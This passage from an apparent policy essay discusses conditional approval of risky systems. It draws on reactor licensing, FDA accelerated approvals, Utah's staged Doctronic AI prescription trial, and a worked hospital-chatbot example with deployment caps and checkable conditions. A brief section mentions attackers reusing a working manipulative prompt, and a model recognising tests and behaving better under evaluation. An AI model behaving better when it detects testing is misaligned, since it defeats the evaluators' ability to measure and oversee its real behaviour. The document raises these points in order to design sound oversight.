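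The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, conceded faster. It had disputed whether one federal agency could penalize another. The NRC replied that it could not license the authority's new Sequoyah plant until the two agencies had settled the question. The authority paid a $29,000 fine in January 1980 and got its license the next month, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #89*.

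An idle plant loses money, so its owner will accept almost any condition that costs less than leaving it idle. Investment in a plant therefore makes a permanent refusal less likely, but it makes conditions that must be met before the plant operates easier to enforce. By contrast, Calvert Cliffs 3 was only a proposal when the NRC refused it a license. Utility Dive describes that refusal as the first denial of a commercial reactor license that the agency upheld.

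### Whether regulators withdraw approvals

Drug approvals are a better test of what happens after launch. *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) examined 18 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval but whose confirmatory trials failed or were never finished. The manufacturers voluntarily withdrew 11 of these uses, and the FDA revoked one over the manufacturer's objection. The other six stayed on the drugs' labels. Withdrawals after bad results typically took more than a year and a half.

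The FDA revoked its approval of Avastin for advanced breast cancer. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials, one of whom called the episode "Armageddon". The official said that companies come to see such an approval as "a vested right", even though they agreed to give it up if the trial failed. Patients and their families questioned the agency's right to interfere, and a newspaper article described in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* called the FDA a "one-man death panel". The agency also chose a slower and more formal procedure than its rules required. Officials remembered the work and the conflict, so the fight they would face in withdrawing a drug weighed on them more than the company's investment.

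Regulators can still act quickly. Lartruvo, a drug for soft tissue cancer, lost its American approval about three months after a trial showed that it did not help patients live longer. European regulators also revoked its approval, according to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal of cancer drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years, though such figures may not yet include recent approvals that will take a decade to withdraw.

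The timing of the confirmatory trial may also matter. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, drug uses that were later withdrawn stayed on the market for a median of 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 31 withdrawals.

Douglas was therefore partly right. Regulators can reverse an approval, but doing so is slow and unpleasant, and the product stays in use in the meantime. When a technology is spreading quickly, that delay may matter almost as much as the final decision.

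An issuer can reduce this pressure by making the approval end unless somebody acts. The U.S. Congress (1972) did something similar when it allowed temporary operating licenses for reactors. The power to grant these licenses expired in October 1973, and the regulator had to cancel a temporary license if the company stopped diligently pursuing a final one. Opponents could still raise any objections at the final stage, including new ones.

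### Why essential mitigations should come first

Suppose the evaluator finds the chatbot unacceptable unless a nurse checks its answers about medication, but lets the hospital group start now and gives it six months to install the nurse's review screen. For those six months, the evaluator has authorized the use it found unacceptable. This would be a mistake even if the evaluator were immune to pressure and the group met its deadline.

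The cost is easy to estimate. Let the chatbot make five serious errors in 10,000 conversations without the nurse and one with the nurse. A clinic with 10,000 conversations a year would then expect 2.5 serious errors in six months instead of 0.5, and two hundred clinics would expect 500 instead of 100. In general:

> Extra errors = (error rate without the mitigation − error rate with it) × conversations per year × years until the mitigation works

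The time in this formula runs until the screen works, which may be well after the deadline, as the late drug trials suggest. If the group opens more clinics during the delay, the number of conversations grows too.

If a safety finding depends on a mitigation, the deployer should have to put that mitigation in place before deployment. Only further evidence should be allowed to come later. To sort its conditions, an issuer can ask of each one whether the system would still be acceptable if the deployer never met it. If not, the deployer should meet that condition before deploying.

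In May 1984, a US appeals court applied similar reasoning to evidence when it ruled that the NRC could not license a reactor before holding any requested hearing on the results of emergency exercises. The court considered those exercises material to the licensing decision, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). An issuer that needs a result to make its decision has to collect it before deciding.

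The same month, the NRC had to decide what must be done before restarting Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which stood next to the reactor that partly melted in 1979. It had ordered both short-term and long-term actions, but it declined to require that certain long-term ones be completed before the restart (*In the Matter of Metropolitan Edison Company*, 1984). That decision was sound only if the reactor was already safe enough without them.

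The Detroit construction permit satisfies the rule, because building the reactor exposed nobody to radiation and the company still needed a definitive safety finding before running it. Douglas worried that the commission would make that finding less strictly once the company had spent the money to build. An issuer can therefore require every essential mitigation before deployment and still face pressure to approve if it lets the deployer spend heavily before the decision.

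Evidence and mitigation can overlap. The chatbot's error figures are evidence if the evaluator wants them only to refine its estimate. But if the evaluator called the chatbot acceptable assuming someone would switch it off when errors rose, the reporting system and the off switch are mitigations. Both must work from the first day of deployment, even though the figures will come later.

An issuer can safely postpone a requirement only if the system is acceptable on the evidence already available, allowing for the chance that the later results will be bad. This applies even if the issuer calls the requirement "further evidence."

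### Small trials and worse alternatives

A trial may be too small to need a mitigation that a full deployment would need. At five serious errors per 10,000 conversations, a trial of 500 conversations without the nurse's check would produce 0.25 serious errors on average, which is within the clinic's limit of one a year. The check is not essential at that scale, so leaving it out does not break the rule, but it must be in place before the system is used on a much larger scale.

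Making a trial smaller helps only if the limit applies to total harm, because each patient faces the same risk per conversation in a deployment of any size. If the evaluator considers that individual risk too high, patients should at least know about it and be able to decline.

A system may also replace something worse. Suppose that nurses giving advice by telephone make eight serious errors in 10,000 calls, and a chatbot without a nurse's check would make five. Using the chatbot would prevent three errors, and waiting six months for the review screen would injure patients. In that case the evaluator should not have called the unchecked chatbot unacceptable, because it had compared the chatbot with a better service that patients could not yet get.

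But a chatbot that is always available may attract conversations that would not have happened by telephone. If only half of its 10,000 conversations replace calls, the chatbot produces five serious errors across all 10,000, while the 5,000 calls it replaces would have produced four. The new conversations may bring benefits that justify the extra error, but the chatbot no longer reduces the total number of serious errors. An issuer that relies on this exception should check how much of the old service the system will replace.

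### When refusal or delay does more harm

A deployer that expects a refusal may look for a more lenient evaluator or skip the assessment. An applicant for a reactor license can't do either, but the hospital group could hire another evaluator at any time. A conditional acceptance would at least keep the first evaluator involved and might persuade the group to add the nurse.

This is a good reason to offer a way forward instead of a bare refusal, but a poor reason to make an essential mitigation a condition to be met later. A group that could ignore a refusal could ignore the condition as easily, and it would have a favorable report to quote. Requiring the mitigation first also keeps the evaluator involved, and the group gets the report only after it has installed the screen. If the group leaves anyway, the evaluator has lost a client but has not endorsed an unsafe deployment.

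Delay also harms people, since some cancer patients would have died sooner without early access to new drugs. But the value of early access varied enormously. Naci and colleagues found that Medicare's extra spending per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

Regulators can partly predict which early approvals will later be withdrawn. In *Predictors of withdrawal*, uses whose early trials showed little benefit on a standard European scale had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal. But 86 of the 130 trials rated on that scale fell into this group, and at least 55 of those 86 uses went on to regular approval, so refusing them all would have blocked far too many that later qualified. The score is more useful for deciding which manufacturers must have a confirmatory trial well under way before they start selling.

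These drug results support allowing some evidence to come later, but not postponing a known safeguard, unless the system is better than the alternative even without that safeguard.

### A decision table

Before using the table, an issuer should ask whether the system is acceptable today without the condition. If it isn't, the issuer cannot accept it with that condition due later. If it is, setting the condition for later is reasonable only when all four answers favor doing so.

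| Criterion | A later condition is reasonable if | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can harm be reversed? | The deployer can put mistakes right for the people affected | Require the mitigation first, or refuse if none would prevent the harm |
| Can anyone check the condition? | An outsider can check it while the system runs | Require it first if it can be checked before launch; if only use can settle it, run a limited trial; if nobody can check it, don't rely on it |
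| Can the issuer enforce it? | The issuer can stop the system after launch | Withhold acceptance until the deployer meets the condition |
| How does harm grow with scale? | Total harm stays tolerable at the full planned scale | Accept only a limited trial, or wait if tests without deployment could show how harm grows |

Suppose the hospital group asks for a verdict covering two hundred clinics, patients of all ages and several languages, but the evaluator has tested the chatbot only with adults writing in English.

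The evaluator starts with the nurse's check. Wrong advice about a dose can cause permanent injury, so the harm cannot reliably be reversed. The evaluator can test the review screen before launch by confirming that the software holds every answer about medication until a nurse releases it. It cannot stop the chatbot afterward unless its contract gives it that power. All three reasons favor requiring the screen before launch.

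Even with the nurse, the evaluator expects one serious error a year at one clinic and two hundred across the group. It also doesn't know whether busy nurses will keep reading the answers carefully, which only real use can show. It therefore adds a further restriction, limiting its acceptance to a trial at one clinic.

The evaluator waits for test results on other languages, because the group can run those tests without exposing patients to the chatbot. It refuses the request concerning children because it knows of no mitigation that would make the advice acceptable.

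The group can open one clinic to English-speaking adults as soon as the review screen works. It has no verdict for the other 199.

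## Setting limits on scale and conditions that can be checked

The evaluator still has to write down its acceptance of the one-clinic trial, in terms exact enough for an outsider to tell whether the hospital group has kept to them. The passage that sets these limits is the operative part of the verdict. For the clinic it could read:

> 1. Version and use: This verdict covers release 4.2 of the chatbot, connected to this clinic's records, when it answers questions that adults send in English between appointments.
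> 2. Cap: It covers the first 10,000 conversations.
> 3. Conditions: The software must hold every answer about medication until a nurse approves it. The nurses must pass the evaluator's test of how well they check these answers before the first patient uses the chatbot, and every three months afterward.
> 4. Expiry: The verdict ends after 12 months, when the cap is reached, or when the group changes the release, whichever comes first.
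> 5. Breach: If the group misses a condition, it must switch off the affected function the same day. The evaluator will publicly withdraw the verdict unless the group shows within 30 days that it has fixed the fault.

Each line depends on the ones above it. A cap of 10,000 conversations means little until the reader knows which conversations count, and a breach clause has to refer to conditions already stated.

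### Which changes need a new verdict

Developers update software constantly. If a verdict names a single release, they must go back to the evaluator for every correction, and they may stop correcting faults or stop consulting the evaluator. Makers of medical AI have this problem on a large scale. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such devices after they go on sale, counts more than 1,500 that the FDA had authorized by June 2026. Their makers generally lock the software once they have authorization.

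The FDA's solution is to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with its original application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, lists the plan's three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer may make, a protocol with the results each change must achieve, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025).

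The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it clears). The developers also had to keep the patients used for retraining out of the final test.

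Holding every update to the original targets prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to perform about as well as the one before it. The protection is weaker for particular groups of patients, because the plan compared their results with those from the previous version. A small permitted loss for one group could recur with each update.

A plan can cover only the changes its writers foresee. Foreseeing them is often difficult with new kinds of AI, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* notes about a European proposal to adopt such plans for devices. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance. But it does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. If a provider could write just "performance improvements",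 the exemption would cover almost anything.

None of the three parts of an FDA plan limits how many hospitals use the device, so an evaluator who borrows the idea still needs a separate cap. For the clinic, the evaluator could let the group update drug information and correct the wording of answers if each new release completes 30,000 fresh test conversations without a serious error. A new underlying model, another language or access to more records would need a new verdict. The expiry line would then cover any change other than the permitted updates and corrections.

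### Calculating a cap

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p. The probability that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of no failures satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n tests pass, an issuer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

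If the issuer will tolerate F failures in the next stage, it can set the cap at the number of uses that would produce F failures at the highest plausible rate:

> Cap on the next stage = F × n / 3

The clinic's evaluator has 30,000 clean test conversations and tolerates one serious error, which gives the cap of 10,000.

Deployment can expand faster when a system is less dangerous. For example, if an assistant that books hospital appointments fails, it sends a patient to the wrong department and wastes a morning. Suppose the evaluator has 3,000 tests without a failure and will tolerate ten failures in each stage of deployment. If the hospital monitors every booking and finds no failures, the bookings from each stage count as further tests.

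| Stage | Clean tests and uses so far | Failure rate is below about | Cap on this stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 43,000 |
| 3 | 56,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 188,000 |
| 4 | 244,000 | 1 in 81,000 | 814,000 |

Each clean stage multiplies the cap by 1 + F/3, or about 4.3 here. For the clinic chatbot, with its tolerance of one error, the multiplier is only 1.33. The hospital group would need 19 clean stages before the evaluator could allow a stage of two million conversations, a year's use at two hundred clinics. It probably wouldn't get that far. If the chatbot makes one serious error in 10,000 conversations, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through the first stage cleanly. To reach two hundred clinics, the group would have to improve the chatbot or persuade the evaluator to tolerate more errors, for example by showing that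 telephone nurses make more.

Expansion can continue after a failure. The issuer replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three, which are the standard 95% limits for counts of rare events. If the booking assistant failed once in its first 13,000 tests and uses, the next cap would be about 27,000 instead of 43,000. After seven failures it would be about 9,900, slightly less than the stage before, even though the evaluator had been willing to tolerate ten.

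The formula limits the average number of failures, not the worst case. If the booking assistant's true failure rate were one in 1,000, a stage of 10,000 bookings would produce more than ten failures about 42% of the time. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of ten or fewer failures, even at that rate, would need to cap the first stage at about 6,200 bookings.

### When the calculation fails

Like the estimate from an AI model's public record, the calculation assumes that somebody notices the failures. If patients report only half of the wrong bookings and nobody else checks, 10,000 uses without a report count as 5,000 tests, and the next cap would be about 27,000 instead of 43,000.

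It also assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones. Ten thousand routine blood test bookings without a failure reveal little about cancer referrals. The evaluator can keep a separate count and cap for each kind of appointment, and should start a new count after any change that could alter the failure rate.

The results must also be independent. If the software has the wrong birth date for a patient who makes five bookings, all five may go wrong together. Five correct bookings for one patient are therefore weaker evidence than one correct booking for each of five patients.

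No adjustment to the formula can account for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for a prompt that works and then reuse it rather than choosing prompts at random. A prompt that would turn up once in a million ordinary conversations may succeed every time for someone who knows it. An issuer can still limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by letting the chatbot open only the logged-in patient's record. The calculation similarly fails if a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, a concern METR raised in its review of Claude Opus 4.6.

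The method fails on rare catastrophes for a different reason. Suppose an issuer will accept one chance in a thousand of a single disaster during the next stage, so that F is 0.001. Three thousand clean tests would then justify one use, and a million uses would require three billion. The first failure among monitored uses would be the disaster itself. An issuer facing such a risk should refuse unless it has a different kind of argument, such as proof that the system has no access to anything it could use to cause the harm.

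### Utah's staged trial of prescription renewals

Utah began a trial of this kind in January 2026, letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of their current medicine, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

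The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties had signed by late October 2025. The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, as long as the company kept to the contract. Expansion was to happen in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
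2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterward.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

By the rule above, 250 patients without a serious error would show only that the rate was below about 1.2%, which allows up to 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. If all 1,250 patients had no serious errors, the upper bound would be 0.24%, or 24 in every 10,000. The contract doesn't limit the number of patients in phase three, when doctors would no longer see most renewals.

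The office has since tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trial was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office must still approve each move. The contract lists at least nine classes of drugs, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Under the old rule, a long run of prescriptions for routine blood pressure pills could have ended advance review of blood thinners too.

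One weakness of counting prescriptions is that 250 of them may come from far fewer than 250 people. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients quickly return to renew a second or third drug, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### What the first five months showed

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the software had recommended it. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

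The higher figure of 97% is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Another doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first accepted. Both doctors relied on the information the software had gathered, so neither could catch a problem that its questions didn't cover. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), whether to require access to records from patients' in-person doctors. Those records would have let reviewers look for information the software had missed.

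Doctronic's contract gives no minimum agreement rate, so nobody can say whether 91% was a pass. Later contracts do. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic would have missed the 98% mark with either figure. For Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams, the minimum is 95%, together with no failure to stop when the rules require it. Doctronic's result would fall short of 95% with one doctor's opinion and pass with two. (Nolla's contract avoids some of this ambiguity by having two doctors review every prescription from the start.)

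Even a numerical threshold can let a weaker system through. If doctors must agree with a system in more than 98% of 250 cases, they can disagree with it in at most four. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time.

Doctronic's own doctors carried out the reviews, and the state has started an independent one. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, includes a status report from about three months into the trial and records no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the software. The office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the danger to "typical users", but we can infer little from that about manipulation. The ban on controlled substances does, however, remove much of the reward for attempting it.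 The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the trial. The officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That was a good reason to continue phase one, but it doesn't support moving to phase two. The American College of Physicians objects to any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, partly because a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

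Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in phase one, so the staged limit had held. But the delay may be due as much to a shortage of patients as to the evidence.

It is unclear how many renewals will be reviewed in the next phase. The contract requires doctors to check every renewal for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases. If each patient renewed one prescription, that would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000, and finding no errors would support an upper limit of 3% on the error rate instead of 0.3%.

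Doctronic also says it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have called many referrals overly cautious. The office says it is in no hurry to do this. A tuned system would be a new version, and the change would most affect renewals that the old version had classified as too uncertain to approve. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of such "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received.

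Utah's limits also apply to each company separately, so AI prescribing in the state can grow even while every company remains in its first phase. In October 2026 Utah approved three more health trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Writing a condition that somebody can check

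Doctronic's original contract named a measure, the rate of agreement with doctors, but no threshold. Vaguer conditions specify almost nothing. If the clinic's evaluator writes that "monitoring should be strengthened", for example, the hospital group could comply by buying a dashboard that nobody looks at.

A checkable condition has six parts:

| Part | In the clinic verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Who acts | The hospital group's director of nursing |
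| What measure | How many of 50 planted medication errors the nurses stop |
| What threshold | At least 45 |
| By when | Before the first patient uses the chatbot, then every three months |
| Who verifies | The evaluator, which writes the errors and reads the software's log |
| Default if nothing is shown | The chatbot stops answering questions about medication |

Written out, the vague sentence becomes:

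> Before the first patient uses the chatbot, and every three months afterward, the director of nursing must let the evaluator place 50 wrong answers about medication in the nurses' queue. The nurses must stop at least 45. If they stop fewer, or if the evaluator has no result within a week of the due date, the chatbot must not answer questions about medication until the nurses pass.

The software must block the planted answers from reaching patients even if a nurse releases them. The evaluator should choose the days without announcing them and copy the kinds of mistakes the chatbot makes, since nurses will easily catch absurd ones.

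The threshold follows from the evaluator's estimate of five serious errors in 10,000 conversations without the nurse and one with the nurse. The verdict therefore depends on nurses stopping at least 80% of serious errors. Nurses who stopped exactly 80% would catch at least 45 of 50 errors slightly less than 5% of the time. A pass mark of 40 would be too low, because nurses who stopped only 75% would reach it about a quarter of the time.

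Regular measurement also reveals problems that incident reports miss. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database cannot detect a gradual decline in an AI device's performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. Incident reports would also miss a nurse checking answers a little less carefully each month, until a dangerous answer got through.

The default protects the evaluator when a group sends no results. Without it, the group has only missed a deadline, and the evaluator has to prove that something is wrong before it can object. Utah's newer contracts for AI that starts treatment have a strong default for emergencies. The company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. For ordinary shortfalls, the Utah office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", which keeps the system at its current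 scale.

The verdict should also name who may loosen a condition. British police chiefs could reverse their own increase in the face-matching threshold within a month because no outside body had to agree. In Utah, the office's director can amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. So far, the known changes have made Doctronic's trial stricter. In the clinic, only the evaluator should be able to lower the figure of 45.

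### Expiry, withdrawal and the case of Makena

A condition can be precise and still have little effect if the approval continues while the parties argue about it. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for women who had already had one premature baby. In an earlier trial, women who received the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The agency required a second trial to find out whether the drug also made babies healthier.

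The results came in 2019. Among about 1,700 women, roughly 11% gave birth before 35 weeks whether they had received Makena or a placebo, and the babies did no better with the drug. The agency's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The approval ended in April 2023, so doctors could keep prescribing Makena for about four years after the trial failed.

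Most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the manufacturer argued that the trial might have missed a benefit for American patients at higher risk. That could have justified another trial, but it was weak grounds for continued sales. Because the approval had no end date, the manufacturer could keep selling the drug until it lost the argument. If the approval had been due to end a year after the results unless the agency renewed it, the manufacturer would have had to convince the agency in order to continue sales beyond that year.

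An expiry date can also end a useful product because a trial ran late or an official was slow. Utah's contract reduces that risk by requiring the company to request an extension at least 30 days before the end, and the office to decide before the contract expires. The end date may be less firm than it looks, though. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office's later guidance allows it to grant two.

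An expiry date alone is also not enough for software, which can reach a million people in a week, so the clinic's verdict ends after a year, after 10,000 conversations or when the release changes, whichever comes first. If the group reaches 10,000 conversations in two months, it needs a new decision then.

An issuer should treat suspension and withdrawal as separate responses to a breach. Suspension can be immediate, as when California stopped Cruise's driverless cars, because the deployer can resume if it proves right. Withdrawal is final, so the deployer should get a fair hearing first. The FDA gave Makena's manufacturer a hearing but did not suspend sales in the meantime. In the clinic, the group must switch off the affected function on the day it misses a condition and then has 30 days to make its case. It should also keep the telephone line staffed throughout the trial so that patients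 can still get advice during a shutdown.

Utah's contract is looser about breaches. If Doctronic misses an obligation, the office may ask for more reports and a plan, and the contract becomes void only if the company cannot produce an adequate plan. But the office may end the contract at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary licensing rules would then apply again.

### Authorizations that a computer can check

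A distant clinic can't easily find out whether an evaluator's verdict is still in force. Saparning proposes a digital certificate that a hospital, insurer or regulator could look up before relying on a system. It would state the verdict's conditions in a form that software can check. It would also contain a hash of the evidence file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so any alteration would change the code. The issuer could revoke the certificate after an incident, a change outside the approved scope or the discovery of bad evidence, and would publish the revocation in a public log.

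Several of the clinic's conditions would work well in this form. Software could confirm that the chatbot is running release 4.2, count the conversations, hold medication answers until a nurse releases them, and prevent the chatbot from starting after the expiry date. It could not detect whether the nurse had read an answer before clicking "release", so the clinic would still need the planted errors.

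A hash can show that nobody has changed a report since the issuer signed it, but a report that was false when signed will still match its hash. Saparning therefore claims too much when he says the hashes would expose fake audits.

He also writes that a system without a valid certificate would automatically become unable to operate, legally and economically. That would happen only if somebody refused to run, buy or insure it. He relies mainly on insurers, who could require an active certificate for coverage. Utah requires companies in its trials to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, which would give insurers that power, but it also lets companies insure themselves.

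A short-lived certificate would enforce the default without anyone having to revoke it. The evaluator could sign a new one every week after checking the logs, and the chatbot would stop without a current one. The evaluator would need a backup, or staff illness could shut down a hospital service. A grace period of a few days would help, as long as it didn't apply after a missed condition.

### What an auditor with no legal power can do

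The clinic's evaluator cannot fine the hospital group or close a clinic. It has to obtain its powers by contract, before it starts work, while the group still wants something from it. Useful terms include:

- The group must stop the affected function when the evaluator gives notice of a breach. If it refuses, the evaluator can ask a court to enforce the contract.
- The evaluator gets direct access to the logs it needs to check the cap and the conditions.
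- The evaluator may publish the operative part of the verdict and any suspension or withdrawal, whatever the confidentiality clause says about other material.
- The group may mention the evaluation in advertising only with written consent, which ends with the verdict. Utah's contract with Doctronic requires such consent for any mention of the agreement.
- The group pays the full fee before the evaluator delivers its finding, so that it cannot withhold money over an unwelcome result.

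The evaluator can also ask the group to write the verdict into its contracts. If clinics can stop paying for the chatbot when the verdict lapses, the group has a financial reason to keep the verdict in force. An insurer could also exclude conversations beyond the cap from its coverage.

Publicly withdrawing a verdict is the evaluator's last resort. The evaluator should keep a web page with the current status of every verdict, so that people can learn of a withdrawal even if no newspaper reports it. The withdrawal notice should give the date, the condition and the evidence the group failed to provide. "We received no test result for the third quarter" is easier to defend in court than "the chatbot is unsafe", and it may be all the evaluator knows.

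The group could ignore the notice, but if it kept advertising the chatbot as independently evaluated, it would risk misleading its customers. A consumer protection agency can investigate that, and the dated notice would be evidence that the group knew of the problem.

Some deployers will reject these terms and look for a more accommodating evaluator. Evaluators could make that harder by adopting the same standard contract. An evaluator working alone can at least insist on the right to publish a withdrawal of its verdict, and decline the job if the deployer won't agree.

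## Wording the verdict so that its conditions survive quotation

The operative part of the clinic's verdict is five lines long, but the hospital group's press office will want a single line. Most people who hear about the verdict will see only that line, or a newspaper's or chatbot's version of it. The phrase "independently evaluated" would be accurate but would leave out all of the verdict's limits.

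Conditions can disappear without anyone trying to hide them. Suppose the verdict passes through a summary, a press release, a newspaper article and a chatbot's answer, and each version has an 80% chance of keeping any given condition. A condition then has a 41% chance of reaching the last reader. If the losses are independent, the chance that three conditions all reach that reader is only about 7%.

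The issuer of a verdict is often the first to drop its caveats. Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) found in *New cancer drug approvals* that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties in the trials of cancer drugs it approved between 2019 and 2022. A doctor who relied on the agency's information for prescribers could not have passed on the rest.

### HireVue and the audit of one assessment

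HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In 2019 a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about the company's analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue later hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which audited one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people at the start of their careers.

In January 2021 HireVue announced the audit's result, along with its decision to stop analyzing faces. Its press release quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". A reader would naturally take "assessments" to mean all of HireVue's assessments.

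Alex Engler, who studied AI policy at the Brookings Institution, argued in *Fast Company* that month that the audit did not support such a broad claim. It had not examined the facial analysis or the predictions of employee performance, which had drawn most of the criticism. Readers also had to accept HireVue's terms to download the report.

HireVue let outsiders read the audit, which many companies would not have done. It also appears to have quoted the auditors correctly, so a rule against misquotation would not have helped. The problem was that the quoted sentence made sense without naming the assessment that was audited. "The early-career assessment works as advertised" would have been just as easy to quote and much harder to misread. It is unclear whether any employer bought a different assessment because of the audit, so the case shows that a verdict lost its scope, but not that a deployer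 used it as a license.

### Facebook's favorable privacy assessment

A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

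In December 2015, ten months into that period, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. An outside app had collected most of the data in 2014, during the previous assessment period. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook had therefore known about the misuse for more than a year when the period covered by the favorable assessment ended, but the public learned its extent only in 2018.

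The assessor had judged the controls against the privacy program as Facebook's own management described it. That is narrower than judging whether users' data was safe, and a program can pass even if its description leaves out the main danger. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in a 2018 paper for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that people mistook these assessments for audits, when they could rest largely on management's assertions.

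Better wording could have warned readers about that reliance, but it could not have uncovered the misuse. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves and barred them from relying primarily on management's assertions.

### What people read into official approval

Drug regulators' announcements have the same problem as the clinic's verdict, and researchers have tested ways to word them. The FDA can designate a drug for a serious condition a "breakthrough therapy" if preliminary evidence suggests it may be substantially better than existing treatments, but in ordinary English a breakthrough has already succeeded.

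*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015) measured how the word "breakthrough" affects people's judgment of a drug. The researchers gave 597 Americans one of five descriptions of the same lung cancer drug, which the agency had approved because it shrank tumors. According to The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs*, 11% of those who read only the facts thought the drug very or completely effective. Adding "breakthrough" raised that to 23%, and adding "promising" raised it to 25%. The share who thought the evidence strong rose from 43% to 59% with "breakthrough" and 63% with "promising".

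Two other descriptions kept the word "breakthrough" but explained that nobody had yet shown that the drug improved survival or symptoms. One added that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials, and the other that it "is contingent" on them. Without an explanation, 31% of people wrongly believed the drug had been proven to save lives. The explanations cut this to 16% with "may be" and 10% with "is". With about 120 people per description, the gap between 16% and 10% could be chance, but an issuer loses nothing by using "is".

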